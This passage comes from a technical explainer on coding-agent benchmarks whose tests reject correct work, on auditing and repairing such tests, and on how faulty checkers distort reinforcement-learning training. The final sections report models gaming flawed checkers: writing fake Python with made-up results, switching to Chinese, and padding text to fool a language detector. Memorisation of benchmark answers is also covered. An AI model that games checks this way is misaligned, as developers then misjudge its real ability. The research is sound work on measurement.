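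The rate was so high partly because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing. Faulty tasks are more common in that group because a faulty test makes agents fail. The other 362 tasks probably have a lower rate, but it is unknown. A rate of 5% would add 18 faulty tasks and bring the total to 20% of the benchmark. Reviewing a few dozen of those 362 at random would have given an estimate for the whole benchmark instead of "at least 16%".

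Auditing only failures also misses some overspecified tests. If o3 happens to make the same choice as a test's author, the task never enters the audit, even though the test would reject correct work from an agent that chose differently. *ELT-Bench-Verified* acknowledges that its audit covered only one agent's failures and that other agents might have exposed other faults.

Even a perfect count of faulty tasks would not give the false rejection rate, because a test that requires an unusual function name may reject nearly every correct solution, while one that requires the most obvious order may reject only a few. The share of faulty tasks shows where repairs are needed, but estimating how often correct work fails requires a sample of attempts.

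#### When every agent fails a task

A task that every agent fails is worth inspecting, but it may not be broken. It may be too hard, or the agents may all lack a tool or run out of time.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined the 51 SWE-bench Verified tasks that none of the ten highest-scoring submissions on the public leaderboard had solved. Before any of these systems existed, human developers had estimated that 14% of the 51 tasks would take under 15 minutes, compared with 49% of the tasks that all ten submissions solved. This suggests that many of the unsolved tasks are hard, but their tests may still be unfair. A harder task often involves more design decisions, so there are more places where its tests could require one particular choice. The roughly seven unsolved tasks that developers expected to be quick are a good place to start looking for faulty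 tests.

A check that accepts its reference solution may still reject other correct solutions. *ProbeAgent* (2026), a study of why agents fail, checked nine test environments that no agent had passed and found that all nine accepted their reference solutions, so none was impossible to pass. But in a random sample of 20 environments from the same collection, six had a wrong expected value or an ambiguous output format. Some checks compared files byte by byte, so they tested spacing and field order that the instructions never specified.

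### Scores above the apparent ceiling

If 82 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified were impossible to pass, no agent could score more than 83.6%. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April 2026, failing about 31 tasks. Even if all of those were among the 82, it passed at least 51 of the 82.

The same calculation works for SWE-Bench Pro. The best model failed 144 of the 731 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that OpenAI's agents and supervising researcher judged to be broken, and at least 105 of the 249 that the engineers judged to be broken.

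These scores don't refute the audits. A faulty test can still let solutions through, and there are several ways to get past one.

An agent can guess a detail that the check requires but the task description omits. OpenAI accepts that some models might come up with `get_annotation`, the name required in the pylint task, without being told. It is a natural name for a function that gets an annotation. If a benchmark counts the best of several attempts, the agent has several chances to guess.

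Weak tests can also raise an agent's score by making some of the "broken" tasks too easy. Weak tests on the remaining tasks can't lift a score above a true ceiling, but they can hide the points lost to strict tests. If an agent loses ten points to strict tests and gains ten from weak ones, its total is accurate only because the two errors cancel.

The third possibility is that the agent has seen the answer.

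### How memorisation helps with overspecified tests

OpenAI noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers had considered almost impossible. One of these tasks, from Django, was to add a way to stop a group of web forms from creating new database records. The tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added `edit_only` in about version 4.1, and it inferred that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

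OpenAI then looked for memorised material more systematically. It gave GPT-5 the description, tests and reference solution for each task, and let it question three other models for up to 15 turns to see what they could recall. A separate judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not given the models the answer. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identifier, and its output included the line numbers of the change.

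Memorisation can raise any benchmark score, but it matters more when a test is overspecified. An agent that has never seen the solution can still pass a fair test by solving the problem. But if a test requires `edit_only`, and only one of two equally able agents has read Django's later release notes, that agent passes and the other fails because of a difference in their training data.

It is less certain how much of the recent progress this explains. According to *Section 6*, an unofficial digest of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, pass rates on SWE-bench stayed stable as Anthropic excluded more and more solutions that looked memorised, and the new model kept its lead. This is good evidence against wholesale copying. But the filter mainly checked for copied code and distinctive comments, so it could miss a patch that is original except for the one name an agent needs to remember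 to pass an overspecified test.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether agents do better on older tasks, which have had more time to spread through training data. Agents might do so if memorisation were important. They found no detectable relationship between a task's age and the success rate of the top ten submissions, but they note that age is only a rough proxy for exposure.

### Can leaderboards still rank the best agents?

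A test so strict that every agent fails it lowers all scores equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. If a checker wrongly rejects the same share of every agent's correct work, the ranking also stays the same, but the gaps between scores shrink. With the error rates from the worked example, a true difference of 10 points between two agents shrinks to 7.6.

A checker distorts rankings most when its false rejection rate differs between agents. If two agents both have a true success rate of 80%, and the checker rejects 10% of one agent's correct solutions and 15% of the other's, they score 72% and 68%, and that 4-point gap is more than enough to reorder the top of a leaderboard.

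The leading entries are in fact so close that they would be hard to rank with perfect tests. Liu and colleagues analysed 134 submissions to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, which date from 2023 to 2025. The top two had each solved 396 tasks. To compare neighbours, they used McNemar's test, which ignores tasks that both agents pass or both fail. If b tasks were solved only by the first agent and c only by the second, the difference is statistically significant when approximately

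|b − c| ≥ 1.96 × √(b + c).

Neighbours among the top thirty typically disagreed on 61 tasks, so one would have needed a lead of about 15 tasks over the other to pass the test. The typical lead was one task, and none of the 29 neighbouring pairs passed. Adding more tasks of the same kind would help very slowly, because the typical neighbouring pair in the top ten with different scores would have needed a benchmark of about 26,000 tasks to pass.

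Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, compared the errors in the tests with the small gaps between agents ranked next to each other, typically 0.2 to 0.4 points. They used the strengthened tests from SWE-ABS, which are designed to catch wrong patches that had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches, with a range of 10.8% to 23.2% across agents.

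Correcting the verdicts reversed 8 of the 18 untied pairs of neighbours in the ranking. Deleting the same share of each agent's passes at random also reversed about 8, so the reversals do not show that the new ranking is more accurate than the old one. The order of neighbours was mostly noise both before and after the correction.

False rejections are harder to study because nobody has published the false rejection rate for each of these agents. Dong, Zhan and Hu therefore simulated them. When every agent had the same rate, from 5% to 25%, no neighbouring pair of agents became distinguishable. When each agent had its own rate, a pair became distinguishable in at most 9% of the simulations. Repairing overspecified tests would probably make the scores more accurate without establishing which agent is first and which is second.

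Better tests can still reveal larger differences. Of the top thirty agents, 23 were statistically indistinguishable from the leader before the correction for wrong acceptances, and only five were afterwards. Both research groups therefore recommend publishing tiers of agents instead of individual ranks. The number of tiers depends on the statistical rule, and Liu and colleagues got two or three for the same thirty entries. They also caution that agents in the same tier aren't necessarily equally good, since a benchmark of 500 tasks may be too small to show the difference.

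## Finding and loosening overspecified tests

Reviewing a sample of attempts gives a rough estimate of how much correct work a benchmark rejects, but someone still has to find and repair the tests responsible. Overspecified tests are harder to find than weak ones, because a rejected patch is evidence against a test only after someone has judged the patch correct.

People often disagree about such judgements. In *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025), seven researchers spent about 882 hours rating 840 tasks on the scales that OpenAI's reviewers had used to build SWE-bench Verified. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Their weekly scores for agreement on whether a task's tests were adequate ranged from about 0 to 0.39, below the 0.67 they considered acceptable. OpenAI's reviewers had reached only 0.41.

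### Two judges that have to agree

Aggarwal and Hu use language models to look for overspecified tests and nothing else. Their prompt describes competent developers who work in the repository and have read the specification, but have seen neither the tests nor the original fix. The model has to decide whether every correct fix that these developers might reasonably write would pass the evaluation tests. It answers on a scale from 1 to 4:

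| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tests check what the specification describes | The report says that `q.clear()` leaves items behind. The test clears the queue and checks that it is empty |
| 2 | The tests add only what a careful reader would infer | The report says that 2.5 rounds to 2 instead of 3. The test also checks that −2.5 rounds to −3 |
| 3 | The tests require one of several valid results | The report asks for a clear error message. The test requires one exact wording |
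| 4 | The tests check how the fix was written | The report says that saving a name with an emoji crashes. The test calls a private helper function and expects the emoji to become "?" |

Two models from different companies, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, score every task without seeing the repository or the reference solution. The reference could help them, but it could also make one set of choices look like the only sensible one. The method flags a task only if both models give it a 3 or 4.

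To measure how accurate these flags are, Aggarwal and Hu needed tasks already known to be overspecified or fine. They collected 344 from earlier audits and public results, used 138 to develop the prompt and kept 206 for the final test. Some of the overspecified tasks were SWE-bench tasks missing from Verified whose tests all three of OpenAI's reviewers had rated as likely to reject valid solutions. The others were SWE-Bench Pro tasks that another team had later repaired. All three reviewers had approved the fine tasks, and at least 90% of the top 30 agents had solved them, with patches that differed from one another.

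In the final test, the two judges together flagged 100 of the 112 tasks labeled overspecified (89%) and 4 of the 94 labeled fine (4%). Those four labels may be wrong, because in each case both judges pointed to a specific choice that the task's tests require and its specification leaves open. But this final test included only clear cases. OpenAI's reviewers agreed so seldom that they must have found many other tasks doubtful, and nobody knows how well the judges do on those.

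In the final test, Claude alone had the same detection and false-flag rates as the two judges together. GPT alone found more of the overspecified tasks (94%) but also flagged 18% of the fine ones. Requiring agreement is still sensible for someone who doesn't know in advance which model is more reliable. The detailed prompt helped a little. On the development tasks, replacing it with a one-paragraph prompt lowered the detection rate from 81% to 72% and raised the false-flag rate from 3% to 6%. All the model calls in the study cost $138.

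#### How many tasks the judges flagged

The judges flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro (35%). Correcting for the measured error rates barely changes the Verified figure. OpenAI found fewer than half as many tasks with narrow tests (49), but it audited only 138 tasks. Two-thirds of the flagged tasks in Verified had a final score of 3, so most of the problems involved exact values, messages or orderings rather than private functions.

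Agents do much worse on the flagged tasks. The top 30 agents solved an average of 31% of them and 88% of the rest. Harder tasks receive more flags, but this doesn't explain the whole gap. Among tasks that OpenAI's reviewers expected to take less than 15 minutes, the agents solved 41% of the flagged ones and 93% of the others.

The 35% figure for SWE-Bench Pro is less certain. No tasks from that benchmark were known to be sound, so the judges' rate of false flags couldn't be measured there. The judges also can't see the repository, where a convention might settle a detail the instructions leave open. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) changed or dropped 141 of the 731 tasks (19%) in their repaired version, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, mainly because the tests required something the instructions never stated. They counted each task only under its main defect, so the true number is probably higher, but the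 gap between 19% and 35% suggests engineers would reject some of the judges' flags.

### Loosening the tests and regrading old patches

If a test is overspecified, loosening the suspect requirement should let some rejected patches pass. Aggarwal and Hu tried this on already published patches from the top 30 agents, so they didn't have to run any agent again.

One of the flagged tasks is django-16667, the date widget that must not crash on an enormous year, month or day. In simplified form, the test and an obvious way to loosen it look like this:

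```python
# Original: requires one particular return value
assert widget.value_from_datadict(data, {}, "day") == "0-0-0"

# Loosened: fails only if the call crashes
widget.value_from_datadict(data, {}, "day")
```

A patch that returns the submitted values fails the first version and passes the second.

In the study, Claude Opus 5.5 edited the tests. It received the specification, the tests, the reference solution and both judges' explanations, but none of the agents' patches. The prompt told it to loosen only what the specification leaves open and to decline if it disagreed with the judges. It could not add, rename or delete tests. A loosened version counted as valid only if it met three conditions:

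1. At least one evaluation test still fails on the unfixed code.
2. The reference solution passes every evaluation and regression test.
3. Patches that solved the task under the original tests still solve it.

Aggarwal and Hu regraded 2,186 patches that had failed evaluation tests but no regression tests. These patches covered 108 of the 117 flagged tasks. The model produced valid loosened tests for 93 of the 108 tasks and left the tests for the other 15 unchanged. Of the 2,186 patches, 1,331 (61%) passed under the new tests.

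Loosening a test lets more patches pass even if the original was fair, so the study needed a control. For 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, the model was given a different prompt, in which the tests were described as fine but it had to loosen one requirement anyway. In another comparison, the model edited both groups of tests without seeing the judges' explanations and could leave the tests unchanged.

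| Tasks | Instructions to the model | Tasks with valid loosened tests | Failed patches that now pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Loosen or decline, with the judges' explanations | 93 of 108 | 61% of 2,186 |
| Flagged | Loosen or decline, without explanations | 82 of 108 | 49% of 2,186 |
| Not flagged | Loosen or decline, without explanations | 0 of 79 | 0% of 417 |
| Not flagged | Must loosen one requirement | 76 of 79 | 29% of 417 |

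The gap between 61% and 29% is large, but its 95% interval runs from 14 to 50 percentage points because there were so few control tasks. Of the 120 control patches that passed, 96 came from five tasks. Aggarwal and Hu read a few patches from each. In four of the five tasks, those patches fixed the case in the bug report but missed a related case that the deleted requirement had covered, so loosening a fair test had let incomplete fixes through.

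The third row gives only partly independent support for the flags. Claude Opus 5.5 left every unflagged test unchanged, but it was also one of the two judges, so this result partly repeats its earlier judgments.

#### A newly passing patch may still be wrong

Aggarwal and Hu checked only a small sample of the patches by hand, and they treat the resulting gains in score as upper bounds. The task pylint-4661 shows why. According to its bug report, pylint should stop keeping data in `~/.pylint.d` and follow a standard that puts program data under `~/.local/share`. The original test required a different folder, meant for cached files, so an agent that followed the report failed. None of the top 30 agents had solved the task, and all 30 of their patches passed the repaired test. But the repaired test accepts almost any absolute path that contains the name pylint, including `/tmp/pylint`, which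 nothing in the report supports.

In METR's study, maintainers found hardly any valid patches among those the tests had rejected, which is another reason for caution. The sample was small, and the maintainers were deciding whether to merge the code, which is a stricter standard than fixing the reported bug. Even so, most of the 1,331 patches probably wouldn't satisfy a maintainer.

If all of them counted as correct, each of the top 30 agents would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or up to 12 percentage points. In the forced control, which had far fewer patches to regrade, each agent gained 2 to 6 tasks. The larger gains would change the rank of 28 of the 30 agents. The two that had shared first place with 396 tasks would drop to third and fourth, and the agent Trae, running the model Doubao Seed Code, would move from third to first with 439.

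Many of these changes in rank could be noise, since neighbouring agents on this leaderboard were already too close to separate. The new leader is only one task ahead of the new runner-up. The old and new orders are also similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.87, calculated from the published scores.

### Other automated auditors

Most automated auditors check for many kinds of defect at once. After trying manual review, Oliva and colleagues built SPICE, which uses a language model to apply OpenAI's rating scales. On 110 tasks, it matched the human majority 87.3% of the time on whether the issue was clear, but only 68.5% on whether the tests were adequate. The researchers then reviewed 48 of its results and agreed with 60% of the test ratings. SPICE occasionally marked simple, valid tests as inadequate. Its scale also combines tests that are too narrow with tests that are too broad, so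 a bad rating could mean that a test needs loosening or tightening. SPICE costs about $5 per thousand tasks, and newer models would probably do better than the ones it used in 2025.

*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) attributes errors in judging tests to fixed rating rules. Its auditor, ExLabel, stores lessons from tasks that people have already labelled and retrieves the relevant ones for each new task. In one Django task, the issue asks for a template filter to be deprecated, but the test requires the exact text of the warning. The model rated this test adequate without the stored lessons, but changed its rating after retrieving a lesson that tests should not impose details the task doesn't require. Even on tasks where all the human reviewers had agreed, ExLabel still wrongly flagged an average of 15.1% of adequate sets of tests.

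PAIChecker compares a bug report with the description and discussion of the pull request that fixed the bug. Before building it, Wang, Xu and He (*PAIChecker*, 2026) read all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found 68 (13.6%) in which the two did not match. They put only one task in their category for tests that require exact text missing from the report. This count looks too low, because the test in django-16667 requires the string "0-0-0" and seems to fit the category, but it is not the task they counted. In SWE-Gym, a similar collection that OpenAI did not screen, the category covered 15.9% of tasks. OpenAI's reviewers therefore probably removed many such tests from Verified, though clearly not all.

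The widest search so far is Auto Benchmark Audit. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, applied it to 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found major problems in 25.7%. These problems include missing information, broken environments and wrong answer keys, as well as tests that are too narrow. To check the tool, they compared its findings with 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had fixed independently. The tool found 14 of them, or 17 counting partial matches.

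#### Finding the right fault

An auditor can flag a faulty task for the wrong reason. Suppose a test requires an unstated function name, but the auditor reports that a library is missing from the environment. A maintainer who relied on that report would try to fix the wrong thing. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* introduces Task Verification Bench, which tests auditors on defects that benchmark maintainers have acknowledged and counts a detection only if the auditor identifies the right defect. Counting any flag as a detection overstated recall by up to 54 percentage points. Under the stricter rule, an auditor based on GPT-5.4 found 35% to 60% of the defects.

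Aggarwal and Hu's 89% counts any flag on an overspecified task as correct. Their judges look for only one kind of defect, so they have fewer ways to be right by accident, but they could still point to the wrong line of a test. The regrading partly checks for this, because on 86 of the 93 tasks with loosened tests, at least one patch that had failed then passed.

The number of problems reported also depends on which model does the audit. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), five models audited the same 50 biology tasks, and the number of problems they reported ranged from 43 to 114.

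*Veritas* (2026) has a stricter standard of proof. It counts a defect as confirmed only after someone has run a counterexample against the real checker. Each finding first goes through a separate step designed to refute it. Of the 565 findings rejected at that step, 83% described intended behaviour or exaggerated the severity of a problem, and only 4% involved misread code or invented numbers. The auditors' mistakes were therefore usually in judging what matters, not in reading the tests. Most of the faults in the audit were checks that were too lenient. This may partly reflect the standard of proof, because showing that a test is too strict also requires someone to judge that the rejected solution is correct.

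Failed attempts by strong agents are a good source of such counterexamples. For SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues flagged 161 tasks by comparing the instructions with the tests and the reference solution. They then ran four combinations of model and agent software on every task and examined the failures, which revealed 39 more tasks that the comparison had missed. In one audited task, a security scanner called Vuls has to list the applications on a Mac. The instructions said to use the application's folder name if no other name was available. Two agents did so and reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample".

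### Loosen the test or state the requirement

The maintainers can repair the Vuls test by accepting both names or by adding a sentence that says to remove the ".app" ending. Similarly, the maintainers of django-16667 could loosen the test or tell solvers to return "0-0-0". Either repair makes the task fairer, but which skill the task then measures depends on the repair.

| | Loosen the test | State the requirement |
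|---|---|---|
| Who makes the choice | The solver | The benchmark |
| Skill measured | Solving the problem, including its design decisions | Solving the problem while following instructions |
| Main risk | The test accepts wrong solutions | The instructions give away part of the solution |
| Old attempts | The maintainers can regrade them | Agents have to try the task again |

SWE-Bench Pro's requirements field is an example of the second repair. Deng and colleagues say its purpose is to narrow the range of solutions until the tests can grade them reliably. Critics call the result "requirements inflation" and object that the field often specifies far more than a solver needs to pass, including details of the reference solution that no test checks.

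The audit for V2 supports them on particular tasks, but it doesn't show that instructions give away the solution in most of the benchmark. Very long requirements often repeated the reference solution in detail. In a task from the email program Tutanota, the instructions named the function to edit and the block of code to change inside it. The repaired version specifies only which error the program must report when decryption fails. But the engineers who reviewed the flags rejected 26 claims that instructions gave away the solution, more than for any other type of defect. They counted giving away the solution as the main defect in only 22 of the 731 tasks.

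#### Two repaired versions of the same benchmark

Two teams have since repaired SWE-Bench Pro, with different policies. According to Aggarwal and Hu, the team behind the first repaired version, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, started with 119 tasks that people had publicly reported as faulty and revised 102 of them. The team revised 75 of these because their tests were too narrow, enforcing a string, type, order or boundary case that the task didn't specify. Aggarwal and Hu used the original versions of these 75 tasks to validate their judges.

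Dan and colleagues, whose V2 came out at about the same time, never changed a hidden test to match the instructions. Under their rule, the instructions must state any behaviour a test checks, but not how the reference solution produces it. They therefore added missing requirements to the instructions for 119 tasks. They dropped another 22 tasks with the same defect, typically because the test checked how the reference solution was written and explaining that would have revealed the solution.

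Adding one sentence can make a large difference. No agent had solved the Vuls task before the repair, and all five systems in the comparison solved it afterwards. On the full set of 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 now scores 99.4%. Part of the rise comes from other repairs to the grading, but a score this high leaves little doubt that the tasks can be solved. It is much weaker evidence of how well an agent would have made those choices on its own.

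Loosening a test changes what the benchmark measures, as Dan and colleagues argue in defense of their policy, but so does adding a requirement. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, recommend that benchmarks report where added requirements came from, because a solver who receives them has a different task from one who sees only the original issue.

#### Choosing between them

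For django-16667, loosening the test is better. No user needs the widget to return "0-0-0", and putting the string in the instructions would turn one programmer's arbitrary choice into a rule. Stating the requirement in the instructions makes more sense when something outside the solution depends on it, such as another program that calls a function by name or reads a file in a fixed format. If a test checks only an arbitrary detail and no fair replacement exists, the maintainers should drop the task.

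Some unstated requirements need neither repair. For example, a git clone should leave files outside its project alone. Stating that requirement would remove what the test is measuring, and a looser test would accept a dangerous program.

### Checking that a repair works

The danger in loosening a test is that it stops catching real mistakes. Before releasing a repaired test, its maintainer should run it on four kinds of code:

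1. The unfixed code, which must still fail, and for the reported reason. A failure caused by a missing import doesn't count.
2. The reference solution, which must pass.
3. Several correct solutions that make different choices, all of which must pass. Patches that passed the old test are a convenient source, but at least one solution should be one that the old test rejected.
4. Known wrong solutions, which must fail. These can be patches that a reviewer has confirmed to be wrong, copies of the reference with a deliberate bug, or fixes that handle only the example in the report.

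Aggarwal and Hu's conditions cover the first two kinds and part of the third. The conditions don't include any known wrong solutions, so nothing stopped the loosened pylint test from accepting `/tmp/pylint`.

The simple repair of django-16667 has the same weakness. Suppose a programmer stops the crash by returning `None`, the value that means the user left the date blank. If the date is optional, the form will then accept an absurd year without complaint and save no date at all. A test that checks only for a crash accepts this fix. A better one puts the widget in a form and checks that the form rejects the date:

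```python
class DateForm(forms.Form):
    day = forms.DateField(required=False, widget=forms.SelectDateWidget)

form = DateForm({"day_year": "9" * 20, "day_month": "1", "day_day": "1"})
assert not form.is_valid()
```

| Solution | Requires "0-0-0" | Requires no crash | Requires the form to reject the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfixed code | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Reference: returns "0-0-0" | Passes | Passes | Passes |
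| Correct: returns the submitted values | **Fails** | Passes | Passes |
| Wrong: returns `None` | Fails | **Passes** | Fails |

The verdicts in bold are mistakes, and only the last test makes none. That test depends on `required=False`. If the date were required, `None` would also produce an error, and the wrong fix would pass. The test should also try an enormous month and an enormous day, to catch a fix that checks only the year.

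Buchanan, Linderman and Re used a similar standard to repair Terminal-Bench in *Benchmarks as Software* (2026). When a task's instructions and tests don't match, the repair has to accept any solution that satisfies the task as written and reject invalid ones. A model can propose the repair, but the benchmark's maintainers review it.

A repair to the instructions needs a different check, because the test stays the same and what has to be checked is whether a reader now has enough information. For V2, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a solution from the edited text. The repair went ahead only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This is a good check for missing information, but it can't detect instructions that give away too much. Instructions that dictated the whole reference solution would pass easily, so somebody also has to read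 them for that fault.

### New versions and old scores

A repaired benchmark needs a new version number because scores from before and after the repair are not comparable. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and released the repaired set as version 2.1. Scores for 19 agents rose by as much as 12 percentage points, but the order of the agents hardly changed (rank correlation 0.958). Someone who compared a new agent's score on 2.1 with an old agent's score on 2.0 could credit the new agent with a gain that came from the repairs.

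If only the tests changed, the maintainers can regrade every saved solution, as Aggarwal and Hu did. The regrade should cover passes as well as failures, and every agent, not just the one whose developers complained. If the instructions changed, the saved solutions are of little use because they were written from the old instructions. The agents have to attempt the revised tasks again, and until they do, the leaderboard should keep their old scores under the old version.

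Measuring each change separately also helps. Besides repairing tasks, SWE-Bench Pro Verified blocked ways for agents to look up the original solutions. Dan and colleagues report that with these blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 failures became passes. A single before-and-after score would mostly reflect the lost access to solutions and could hide any gain from fairer tests. Publishing the verdict on every task for each version lets others separate the two effects.

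## What wrong rejections do to a model in training

After maintainers repair an overspecified test, they can regrade the saved solutions. But if a developer has already trained a model with that test, the old grades have changed the model, and the only sure remedy is to train it again.

### One wrong verdict in a group of four

In training on checked rewards (RLVR), the checker's verdict on each attempt is a reward of 1 or 0. A widely used algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compares several attempts at the same question and gives each one an *advantage*:

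advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely, and the effect is stronger the further the advantage is from zero.

Suppose two of four attempts are correct. An accurate checker gives rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the checker instead rejects the second attempt because it gives its answer as 0.5 and the answer key has 1/2, the rewards become 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433.

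| Attempt | Correct? | Advantage with an accurate checker | Advantage after the wrong rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | +1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | Yes | +1 | −0.58 |
| 3 | No | −1 | −0.58 |
| 4 | No | −1 | −0.58 |

Training now discourages the second attempt exactly as much as the two wrong ones. It also encourages the first attempt more strongly than before, including its way of writing fractions.

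If the checker rejects both correct attempts, all four rewards are 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. Xu and colleagues found that wrong rejections make groups of attempts with all-zero rewards more common, particularly early in training.

Wrong rejections can harm a good model more than a weaker one. If all four attempts are correct and the checker rejects one, that attempt gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58. An accurate checker would have given all four the same reward and left the model unchanged. With the wrong rejection, the model can learn only which form of a correct answer the checker accepts.

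### How random errors weaken the signal

Suppose that a checker errs at random. It rejects a correct attempt with probability r and accepts a wrong one with probability a. A correct attempt then earns 1 − r on average and a wrong one earns a, so the difference is

J = (1 − r) − a = 1 − a − r.

This is the same quantity that appears as the divisor when correcting a benchmark score for known error rates. Subtracting the group mean lowers both averages equally, so it leaves J unchanged. Dividing by the standard deviation adds a second factor. If a share p of the attempts are correct, the checker accepts a share q = a + pJ. In a large group, the average advantage of correct attempts then exceeds that of wrong ones by

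J / √(q(1 − q)).

For a checker that rejects 20% of correct attempts and accepts no wrong ones, J is 0.8:

| Share of attempts that are correct | Difference with a perfect checker | Difference with this checker | Signal that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 2.95 | 88% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.63 | 82% |
| 90% | 3.33 | 1.78 | 53% |

The same error rate therefore costs a strong model more of its learning signal than a weak one.

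Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used J to predict how whole training runs would go. If J is positive, the model eventually becomes as accurate as it would with a perfect checker, but takes longer. If J is zero, it makes no systematic progress, and if J is negative, it gets worse. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with artificial errors in the rewards, and, as predicted, its accuracy started to fall when J dropped below zero.

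Their equations also show that false rejections slow the last stage of learning. After t steps, the share of wrong answers shrinks in proportion to 1/t² if the checker never rejects correct work, but only in proportion to 1/t if it sometimes does. Late in training, cutting the remaining mistakes to a tenth therefore multiplies the total number of steps by about three without false rejections and by about ten with them.

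These predictions hold only if the errors are random among correct attempts and among incorrect ones, the model already solves the problem occasionally, and training continues long enough with no penalty for moving away from the original model. Many training runs include such a penalty, called a KL penalty. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with this penalty, random errors lower the accuracy at which the model settles. The errors weaken the push towards correct answers but not the penalty, so more training doesn't close the gap.

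Overspecified checks break the first condition because they reject the same kinds of solution every time. An average false rejection rate of 20% could mean that every correct attempt has a one-in-five chance of failing, or that the checks on a fifth of the tasks reject nearly all correct work. In the second case, the model learns almost nothing from those tasks and learns normally from the rest. Real errors seem to cluster. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight attempts at the same question, although question difficulty may explain part of it.

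### Checkers that always reject the same thing

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied grading errors that follow a pattern. They chose a task that a program can grade perfectly, sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and then added faults to the grading. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps each, with four attempts per question.

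One faulty checker rejected correct answers that contained `\[`, which starts a displayed formula in LaTeX, and another rejected correct answers that lacked it. Other checkers accepted wrong answers that were close to the true value or contained a particular word. The table gives each model's accuracy on new questions after training.

| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
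| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with `\[` | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers without `\[` | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with the word "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with the word "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

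When the checker rejected `\[`, the models first stopped using it and then improved almost as usual, which Egashira and colleagues call a *delay*. With two of the false acceptances, accuracy reached a *plateau* well below the normal level. With "python", accuracy *collapsed*, and the model wrote something resembling a Python program followed by a made-up result, which the checker rewarded every time.

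The difference arises because training makes false rejections rarer and false acceptances more common, as the model produces fewer of the attempts that lose reward and more of those that gain it. In the runs where the checker accepted near misses, it was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly all attempts then had the same reward, and learning stalled.

The checker's initial error rate was a poor guide to the models' final accuracy. When the researchers accepted near misses on only one side of the true value, the checker made fewer errors at first, but the models ended up less accurate. This was probably because the rewards pushed them to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

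#### Answering in Chinese

The most extreme checker rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first meant nearly all correct answers. Both models still learned to solve the problems, but after a longer delay. Qwen began to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that made the program that identified the language get it wrong.

Egashira and colleagues count these runs as delays because they measure only whether the final number is right. But a correct answer in Chinese is worse for someone who asked in English, and padding helps nobody. The model has learned arithmetic along with a habit that is useful only for getting past this checker. A developer who looked only at the accuracy curve would miss the habit and consider the run successful.

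Some of these habits are harmless. Gupta and Joshi mention models that learned to put their answers in a box because Math-Verify rewarded it. Whether a habit does harm depends on whether users would accept the form the checker demands.

A model can learn to avoid a wrong rejection only if it sometimes produces an acceptable form by chance. If a checker rejects every answer in some subject, the model has nothing to learn from in that subject. In coding, a model might sometimes guess a natural function name such as `get_annotation`, and training could reinforce the guess. It is far less likely to guess the string "0-0-0" for an invalid date. If a test required that string, all four attempts in most groups would score zero.

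### Evidence that the damage can last

The results for OLMo in the table don't fully support the claim that false rejections only delay learning. Randomly rejecting half of its correct answers left it 13.5 percentage points below normal, and rejecting answers without `\[` left it 8.9 points below. Longer training might have closed these gaps, but developers' budgets limit how long they can train.

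*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether extra computing power could make up for random errors. The experiments used two small Qwen2.5 models, school-level mathematics problems and a growing number of attempts per question. The accuracy gap persisted, and each increase in computing power helped less than the one before.

In the same experiments, false rejections reduced accuracy faster than false acceptances. Rad and colleagues found the reverse on Python tasks. Their model scored 20.8 with no grading errors. At J = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

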